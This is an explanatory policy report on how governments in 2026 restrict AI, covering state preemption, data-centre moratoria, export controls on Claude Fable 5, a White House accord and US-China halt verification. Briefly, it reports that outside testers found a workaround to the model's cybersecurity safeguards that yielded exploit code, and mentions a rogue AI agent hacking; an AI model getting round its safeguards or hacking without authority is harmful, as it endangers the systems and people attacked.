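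The November election changed how broad federal preemption of state AI rules might be. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. The bill began partly as protection from state rules, but her new version could add to them by requiring disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build better ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

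Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and about 290 in the House, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to restrain the new Congress. Republicans alone also lack the votes to preempt state AI laws, and for now those laws stand unless a court overturns them.

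Delay does not help companies in this dispute. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

### Pauses on data centres

In May 2026 New York's Governor Hochul said that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" on large data centres and didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). On 4 June the legislature passed a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July Hochul ordered a pause of her own, saying that the scale of the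 30 pending applications had persuaded her.

Her order stops the state's environmental agency from processing certain permits for sites that can use at least 50 megawatts, unless the application was complete before that date. Towns and counties can still issue their own permits. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but it ends only when the state finishes an environmental review, for which the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

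The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. Developers would not lose that whole sum if they could build later. At the 10 per cent return assumed earlier for investors in Anthropic, tying up $10 billion for a year would cost them about $1 billion, and less if they had not yet spent most of the money.

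The legislature's bill is stricter in most respects. Its moratorium starts at 20 megawatts, and it would require data centres to supply their own power, some of it renewable. However, unlike Hochul's order, it exempts projects already under construction. Supporters were still urging Hochul to sign the bill on 2 December (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). She has until the end of the year to decide.

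In July, Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, called twelve months "far too long" for a data center moratorium and predicted that companies would invest elsewhere, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). A plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause would destroy well-paid jobs. By October, however, Tech:NYC was calling Hochul's order "pretty moderate" and preferred it to the legislature's bill.

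In Texas the pause was shorter and had a weaker legal basis. Governor Greg Abbott stopped new connections to the electricity grid in August and ordered an audit of data centre projects. On 21 September he wrote to the state's environmental regulator, asking it to withhold permits until the grid operator finished its review. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners found in October that the regulator was still clearing some construction permits, and the regulator then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system.

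The regulator resumed reviewing permits two weeks after Abbott lost the election. It said the grid operator had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities, although the full findings were not due until 10 December. One early permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants tighter rules, called Abbott's directive "very flimsy" in Head Topics' *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*. She argued that he should have called a special legislative session if he wanted a lasting pause.

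Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia have promised pauses, but these have no legal force yet because neither takes office until January. Hinojosa wants hers to last until the legislature passes new protections, so opponents in the legislature could prolong it by refusing to act. Analysts at TD Cowen think the rush of permits under Abbott will increase pressure on her to be firm, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Bottoms told CBS News that she would also look at the incentives Georgia gives developers. Neither has published an order, so it is unclear which projects would be exempt. An order to state agencies may have little effect on permits that counties issue.

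### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 case was different because the government acted within days and the restriction affected a product already on sale. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

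The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its AI models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, testers at Amazon and five other companies had found that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic said the workaround exposed only routine defensive tasks, and that GPT-5.5 and other competing models could find the same flaws. If so, the order penalised one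 company for a problem its competitors shared. Anthropic also argued that no advanced model resists every such attack, so withdrawing a model for each one would make releases almost impossible.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations to use Mythos 5. Benno Kass, a department spokesman, said officials had worked to keep the United States ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had "lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5" (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Users began to regain access on 1 July.

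The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also added a filter that detects the reported technique and sends those requests to an older model. The company says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. Axios found it unclear what, if anything, had changed about access for foreign nationals, the subject of the original order.

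The suspension probably cost Anthropic far less than the $5.3 billion estimated earlier for a month without any sales, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could still pay for older Claude models. A suspension a year after launch would have cost much more, because businesses would by then have built products on the model.

### The cases compared

The table also includes three smaller bills, which the following paragraphs explain.

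| Rule | Main cost | Who objected | Changes and official reason | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Audits, ability to shut down, no risky releases | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors | No new regulator or perjury penalty; then a veto, because it judged models by size | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Trade groups | No outside audits; Newsom said it balanced safety and growth | In force |
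| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Trade groups, investors | No ban on risky releases, lower fines; to match California | Starts in January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Assessments of high-risk uses | Technology companies, Justice Department | Mainly notices instead; to reduce the burden on business | Replaced before it started |
| EU high-risk duties | About 5–9% of a system's price | European companies | Start 12–16 months later; standards not ready | Postponed |
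| Federal preemption | Loss of state protections | States, civil liberties groups | From a ten-year limit to overriding weaker laws only; to keep stricter state protections | No statute |
| New York accuracy warnings | A notice on screen | Trade groups, film industry | Veto; too broad, free speech | Sponsor seeks a compromise |
| New York chatbot toys | Sales of one product | No major opponent reported | Five-year ban; to protect children | Signed |
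| Illinois POWER Act | Reports on water and energy use | Data centre industry, some unions | A much shorter alternative; too many open issues | Under negotiation |
| New York data centre pause | About $10 billion of projects delayed | Tech:NYC, building unions | Narrower than the legislature's bill; to act sooner | In force |
| Texas permit pause | Delayed projects | Campaigners thought it too weak | Ended early; information gathered | Over; the grid pause remains |
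| Georgia data centre pause | Delayed projects | Not yet tested | None yet | Promised for January |
| Claude Fable 5 controls | Loss of one new model | Anthropic | New safeguards; national security | Lifted on 30 June |

### Do duties to disclose survive?

One common claim is that governments keep rules requiring AI companies to disclose information but drop rules requiring them to stop risky activities. California and New York fit this claim well, since both legislatures passed a ban on releasing risky models but the states ended up with rules that mainly require disclosure. In Colorado, notice requirements replaced most of the testing requirements.

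In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill requiring AI accuracy warnings and, a few days later, signed a five-year ban on toys containing AI chatbots. The vetoed bill would have made every generative AI platform display a notice that its output might be inaccurate. Complying would have cost companies very little, and ChatGPT already shows such a notice. The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several legislators. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul objected that the bill would have covered art and fiction and might have violated free speech protections.

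In Illinois, the POWER Act would make data centres report their water and energy use, among many other duties. It failed to pass in the spring and autumn sessions, and a sponsor then offered a 48-page alternative to the 638-page original, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*. Negotiators hope to have new wording by 18 December. The reporting duties have not passed partly because they are in the same bill as more expensive energy rules, so their failure so far is weak evidence of whether a bill with only reporting duties would pass.

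The cases only weakly support the claim that disclosure rules fare better than bans and pauses. Three of the five disclosure rules survived (SB 53, the rewritten RAISE Act and Colorado's notices), while New York's warnings and the Illinois reporting duties have not become law. Three of the six bans and pauses are in force (New York's data centre pause, its toy ban and Europe's prohibitions). The two bans on risky releases failed, and the governor vetoed Maine's data centre moratorium. One more failed disclosure rule would make the two success rates equal. These totals leave out Georgia's promised pause and the temporary measures on Fable 5 and Texas permits.

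The bans and pauses that survived also each covered one kind of site or product and had a purpose voters could easily see. A ban on risky releases would have affected every leading developer's main product and required officials to judge how likely a disaster was. New York's decisions also fit Culpepper's theory that business does best when few voters are watching. Hochul made the data centre pause central to her campaign, while a rule about text on a screen attracted little attention.

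### Delay and dilution

Most of the cases support the second claim, that companies succeed more often by delaying or weakening a rule than by defeating it. Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it and rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and the POWER Act has stalled. These five cases outnumber the three outright defeats, which were SB 1047, Maine's moratorium and New York's accuracy warnings.

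But all three defeats were vetoes of bills that a legislature had already passed. Opponents had to convince only the governor, who might hope to run for higher office or fear losing investment. A veto may also not be final. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to SB 53 a year later, and the sponsor of the bill on accuracy warnings hopes to reach a compromise with Hochul. The two California bills can be counted either as one long negotiation that ended in dilution or as a defeat followed by a weaker law.

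A milder restriction can also protect companies from a stronger one. If Hochul vetoes the legislature's moratorium because she considers her own pause sufficient, smaller data centres will avoid a pause, and Tech:NYC will have gained from an order it first opposed. If she signs the bill, the industry will have lost twice in six months, first over whether to have a pause and then over how strict it should be.

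### Rules nobody proposed, and changes that made sense

These histories all begin with a proposed rule, so they miss rules that officials never proposed because they expected resistance. In May, for example, Hochul told reporters that she did not want New York to seem inhospitable to the industry. If public opinion had not shifted, she might never have ordered a pause, and that comment would have been the only evidence of structural power.

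It is also hard to tell from case histories whether officials gave in to company pressure or took good advice. Companies wanted perjury penalties removed from SB 1047, but a legislator who didn't care about their profits might also have thought it harsh to prosecute engineers over uncertain predictions. Europe's missing standards and Hochul's point about fiction are serious reasons too. A fairly good test is whether an official's later decisions fit the reason given. Newsom later accepted a size threshold in SB 53, which counts against his explanation for vetoing SB 1047. The Commission will face a similar test in 2027 if the standards are ready and companies ask for another delay.

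## When the government treats AI as a strategic priority

A national government may want advanced AI for its own purposes, which would give it reasons to resist a restriction even if no company objects. The Trump administration set out its aims in *Winning the Race* (The White House, July 2025). In the foreword, the president calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

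### Rivalry and military use

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump sees AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". If he is right, a country that delays by a few months could lose everything it hoped to gain. So far, though, AI companies have still done well in second place. Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly overtaken each other, and both have kept growing. Trump's view would be more plausible if AI systems came to do most AI research, because a small lead could then widen quickly.

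The armed forces are also customers. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the four contracts are worth less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the Pentagon probably needs the companies more than they need its money. If training halted, soldiers and intelligence analysts would still have the models they already use, so defence officials would object mainly because Chinese models might go on improving.

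### How much growth depends on AI

Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to American growth. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth over the whole year.

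Imports explain much of the gap. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company buys servers for $100 million and $70 million of that pays for foreign parts, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million. Furman counted the full amount of investment, and his category also includes computers and software unrelated to AI. Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners subtracted imports and estimated that AI had provided a fifth to a quarter of growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

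These figures are all for 2025, and spending has risen a lot since. UBS economists think the largest technology companies could spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, well above the $1.4 trillion in the UBS forecast quoted earlier, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

The estimate that subtracts imports better reflects what a halt in construction would cost the United States, because the imports would stop too. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips, would bear much of the remaining loss. But this estimate leaves out the effect of share prices. Rising AI shares have encouraged richer Americans to spend more, as Rugaber and colleagues note, so a restriction that lowered those prices could also hurt restaurants and car dealers.

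### Taxes and public shareholdings

The US Treasury depends less on AI for tax revenue than one might expect from the growth figures. In 2024 the federal government got about 84 per cent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes and about 11 per cent from corporate income tax. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, so a profitable company that spends more on servers pays less tax that year. If a halt stopped this spending, corporate tax receipts might rise for a while, although the government would collect less from shareholders and highly paid staff.

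Some local governments depend on AI much more. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, studied five localities with established data-centre industries. Data centres provided less than 1 per cent of local revenue in one and 31 per cent in another.

Governments are also becoming shareholders. In August 2025 the US government bought just under 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. That is about 0.1 per cent of a year's federal spending, so protecting the stake would be a poor reason to block a law. Officials have a stronger incentive to protect a deal from December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. On $10 billion of sales, the government would receive $2.5 billion, which it would lose by tightening its export controls.

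Norway has far more at stake. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds around 20 trillion kroner, and its largest holdings include Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the fund's managers estimated that a collapse in AI shares could reduce its value by up to 35 per cent. The government aims to spend no more than about 3 per cent of the fund a year over time, which is about 600 billion kroner now and would be about 390 billion after a fall of that size. Norway nevertheless announced plans in 2025 to adopt the EU's AI Act, which suggests that a large public shareholding does not by itself prevent a government from regulating AI. But those rules would probably have little effect on the price of American shares, so Norway has not yet had to decide whether to support a restriction that would greatly reduce the fund's value.

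### Washington in 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. He has since restored part of it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers choose whether to submit their most capable models for government review before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Ten days after the order, the administration used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5, so developers know that the government can still act if it dislikes what they release.

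On 26 September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI in general. Voters could therefore mistake the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose for a ban on all AI.

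The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it is not a restriction in the sense used here. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

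On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too. The auditors may start work a month before the companies settle the standards. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, so it could become the basis for a law. It could also be used to argue that no law is necessary.

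Talks with China have produced less so far. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, but he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

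Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but other accounts of the meeting do not mention such an agreement, so it needs confirmation.

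Losing the midterms did not make Trump more willing to restrict AI at home. On 20 November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, although he had not yet told his staff about it. In September he had warned that local opposition would force data centres overseas. Such a tax would make that warning less believable and so weaken the companies' structural power, at least at the national level. It would also itself be a restriction on where companies can build.

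The day before, the Republican-led Senate had passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. WFTV reports that the bill, which still has to pass the House, would also make data centres pay for the energy they use and for grid upgrades. It would help the industry build faster and address one of voters' main complaints.

### Europe, Britain and South Korea

The table compares the American strategy with those of the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

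| Government | Strategy paper | Main promise | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Winning the Race* (2025) | Global dominance, faster permits for data centres | Export controls; voluntary review and audits |
| European Union | *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) | €200 billion of investment, three times the data-centre capacity | Binding, with the high-risk duties postponed |
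| United Kingdom | *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) | Twenty times the public computing capacity by 2030 | No general AI law |
| South Korea | *National AI Strategy* (2024) | A place among the top three AI powers by 2027 | Binding, with low fines |

The EU and South Korea have both called AI a priority and still passed binding rules. South Korea has a strong reason to avoid harming the industry, because chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety measures for the largest models. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

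In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The protection-for-sale model implies that countries without large AI companies should find it easier to pass restrictions, and Britain does not fit this prediction well. One explanation is that the government hopes to attract foreign companies. In September 2025, American technology firms promised to invest £31 billion in Britain.

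The EU and South Korean laws regulate companies, but they also exempt AI used only for military or national security purposes.

### Does priority status block restraint?

People who expect governments to resist restrictions can point to all of these incentives. A president who has promised dominance in AI looks inconsistent if he orders a halt, and his defence, trade and finance officials each have their own reason to advise against one. The companies can also present their interests as the nation's. Such a government may also try to stop others from restricting AI, as the Trump administration has with state laws.

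The opposing argument is that states control what they consider strategic. They license its sale, keep its details secret and decide which foreigners may own it. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of China, which strictly controls training data and foreign AI systems as part of its plan for an independent AI industry. They argue that countries may accept slower innovation and higher costs if they see AI as essential to national security. On this view, a government that compares AI to enriched uranium is more likely to stop it than one that regards it as an ordinary consumer product.

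Export controls are the best test, because they have cost some of America's most valuable companies a lot of money. Since October 2022 the government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and it tightened the rules after Nvidia designed new chips to stay just within them. *Winning the Race* describes export controls and security screening as "essential tools", according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that the administration also restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import.

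So a government that treats AI as a priority can impose large losses on the industry. But these controls exist to keep the United States ahead, and officials have relaxed them when they thought sales would serve that aim better. Nvidia at first needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and did not expect to get one. Within four months, it was allowed to sell the chip in return for giving the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive had argued that cutting China off would only help Chinese chip makers. His success shows that lobbying can also loosen strategic restrictions, especially when a company can present its sales as helping the country stay ahead.

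The government's treatment of its suppliers is a harder test, because it needs their products. Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's models cost the company business and deprived the armed forces of a tool they were using. But the order aimed to remove limits on AI, since Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The administration also requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and "ideological neutrality" first, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

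The Fable 5 case comes closest to restraint. Officials took a leading company's newest model off the market in three days because they thought it was dangerous, despite the lost revenue and disappointed users. But they did not limit what Anthropic could train next.

The evidence therefore partly supports each argument. Priority status makes governments more willing to decide who gets AI and what they use it for, but less willing to slow its development. They could become more willing to slow it if officials came to see training more powerful models as itself a threat to national security. They would probably need a new law to do so, because export controls govern who may receive a chip or a model and don't clearly let the government stop a company from training a model domestically.

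State control also has a drawback for anyone who wants restraint. A government that moved advanced AI development into secret military sites could stop companies from competing recklessly, but neither voters nor other countries could tell whether it had slowed the work.

### The cost of stopping alone

A country that halts training alone loses the economic benefits and may fall behind its rivals, and it still faces the danger from their models. If every country halts, each still loses the economic benefits, but none falls behind and the danger shrinks for all.

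Suppose that if the United States and China both halted, each would avoid harm worth 12, and if only one halted, each would avoid 40 per cent of that harm, or 4.8. A country that halts loses 5 in growth. If it halts alone, it loses another 6 by falling behind, and the other country gains 6. The table shows the result for the United States, where zero means that both countries carry on as now.

| | China continues | China halts |
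|---|---|---|
| United States continues | 0 | 10.8 |
| United States halts | −6.2 | 7 |

The United States and China would both be better off if both halted AI development than if both continued. But each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so each could sincerely want a joint halt and still refuse to go first.

Verification can change this. If China halts and the United States secretly continues, the United States gains 10.8 as long as nobody notices. If inspectors catch it early, the agreement collapses and both countries return to zero. Keeping the agreement is worth 7, so cheating is worth less on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 35 per cent. Inspectors could miss some hidden computers, but they would have to detect the cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

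The result also depends on how dangerous the models are. If a joint halt would prevent harm worth 30 instead of 12, halting alone would be worth slightly more than continuing (12 − 11 = 1), even if China never stopped. So two people who agree about what China would do can still disagree about halting alone if one expects a disaster and the other expects occasional accidents.

A country with a large lead could stop alone for some months without falling behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes him freer to talk to China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But in September Trump gave the lead as a reason not to cooperate with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

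The leading country may also lose less by stopping alone than is assumed in the table if its rival learns from it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers. If American companies stopped producing better models, competitors that copy them would slow down too, though probably by less.

According to Barnett, verification would require governments to count existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and install equipment that can tell training from ordinary use. Satellite images and electricity records could help find hidden sites. He estimates that an advanced model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could therefore verify a halt to training much more easily than a halt to the use of existing models. It may be impossible to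 prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.

This would become harder over time, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that needed 50,000 chips today would need about 1,850 after three years at the slowest rate, or about 14 after two years at the fastest. He concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably also have to limit some research, which governments would find harder to inspect than buildings.

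Military data centres would be the most sensitive sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties although neither trusted the other. He doubts today's leaders would accept such inspections for AI, but thinks they might if they feared a race to catastrophe. The incident channel Trump and Xi agreed on is much more limited. It could help one government convince the other that a rogue AI agent's hacking was not a deliberate attack, but it would not reveal whether either country was training a forbidden model.

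Many restrictions, such as a duty to publish safety plans or a ban on chatbots in toys, do nothing to help China catch up. The race argument is strongest against a long halt to training, and companies that use it against milder rules should have to explain how each rule would make the country lose its lead.

### If AI paid for the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, concerns a later stage, when AI does most of the work that people do now. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even selfish rulers have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI systems did this work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, rulers would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. This could happen without anyone seizing power, as each government handed one task after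 another to AI because it saved money or because a rival had already done so.

A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would find it very hard to restrict AI. If they provided 60 per cent of its revenue and a halt halved their payments, it would lose 30 per cent of its income. Strikes and tax revolts would also put much less pressure on the government, so citizens would have fewer ways to insist on a halt.

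Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with states that depend on oil revenue. The evidence on those states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, partly because their governments could keep taxes low and spend freely. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

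A different reply is that people keep their votes when they stop paying taxes. Pensioners pay less tax than workers in most rich countries, and politicians still fear them. Citizens could also use AI to monitor officials and organise against them. The paper's answer is that elections depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as clerks who won't falsify a count and soldiers who won't fire on a crowd. If AI systems replaced these people, elections might continue without constraining those in power. That answer is convincing only if the systems obey whoever is in power, which depends as much on how governments design and control them as on who pays the taxes.

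For now, the American government's dependence on taxes on people's earnings gives it a reason to slow AI down. If AI replaced workers before governments had found a way to tax the profits from AI, governments would lose revenue and have more unemployed people to support. The danger that Kulveit and his co-authors describe would come later, once governments had adapted.

If the theory is right, places that already depend on data-centre taxes should be slower than their neighbours to impose limits. Loudoun County in Virginia, the most dependent of the places that JLARC studied, ended automatic approval of new data centres in March 2025, and its elected board now considers each one. But the change did not affect existing data centres, so the county risked only future revenue.

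## Past restrictions on industries with investors and users behind them

Democracies restricted profitable, popular and strategic products long before AI. The table lists seven cases, chosen because a democratic government restricted, or tried to restrict, a product with large revenue, many users or strategic importance. The list is incomplete, so it can't show how often restrictions survive in general.

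| Restriction | Who lost | Who resisted | What the government did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical makers and their industrial customers | The industry, until 1986 | Signed a treaty in 1987, later agreed a full phase-out | Yes |
| US supersonic airliners | Boeing, its suppliers and workers | President Nixon, manufacturers, unions | Ended funding in 1971, banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 | For over 50 years |
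| German nuclear power | Four electricity companies | The companies, mainly in court | Ordered closure in 2011 | Yes; the last plants closed in 2023 |
| Huawei in British 5G networks | Huawei and mobile operators | Both | Banned purchases in 2020, ordered removal by the end of 2027 | Still in force |
| Stockholm's congestion charge | Drivers | Centre-right parties | Held a trial and a referendum | Yes |
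| Alcohol in the United States | Brewers, distillers, drinkers | Brewers, later some rich taxpayers | Banned sale from 1920 | Repealed in 1933 |
| French fuel-tax rise | Drivers, especially outside cities | The "yellow vest" protesters | Cancelled it in December 2018 | Never took effect |

Boeing, Huawei, the chemical makers and the German utilities all lost, although Olson's theory predicts that they would resist most effectively because they were few, rich and well organised. Both restrictions that failed took something from millions of ordinary people. This pattern may partly reflect which cases historians remember, and the list again leaves out rules that nobody dared to propose.

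### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, expanded insulating foam and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont still lost the dispute over aerosols. Johnson Wax and other large customers dropped CFCs in 1975, before federal agencies proposed a ban.

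DuPont publicly accepted international limits on CFCs in September 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this decision mainly to the company's interests. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, and after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole DuPont expected strict American rules. It had also identified possible substitutes, but these would cost 5 to 10 times as much, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont expected to make more money from them than its smaller rivals would.

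Rules on CFCs in the United States alone would have hurt DuPont while its European competitors kept selling. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a campaign group's account of its own lawsuit, a settlement required the government to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. The Reagan administration then had a reason to seek a treaty, because American companies might otherwise have faced a ban alone.

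The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by 2000. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later the company called for a complete phase-out, after an international team of scientists reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 per cent over some populated areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The timing supports DuPont's claim that it followed the science, but the company had begun moving to substitutes two years earlier, so the findings may have sped up its exit from CFCs more than caused it.

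Substitutes made the treaty acceptable even though many were not ready. In 1988, alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Refrigerator manufacturers could accept more expensive chemicals because chemicals made up a small part of a refrigerator's price. Falkner (2005) argues that these industrial customers and the technology available to them then shaped the pace of the phase-out. Some moved faster than DuPont wanted. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, so they never bought DuPont's substitute.

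DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly 2 per cent of its total sales, so it could give them up and remain a large, profitable company. Anthropic and OpenAI could not give up new models so easily, and they do not have a higher-priced replacement to sell if a government bans the old product. A cloud company might be a closer parallel, because its finished data centres would gain from a limit on new ones.

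### Germany's utilities, Boeing and Huawei

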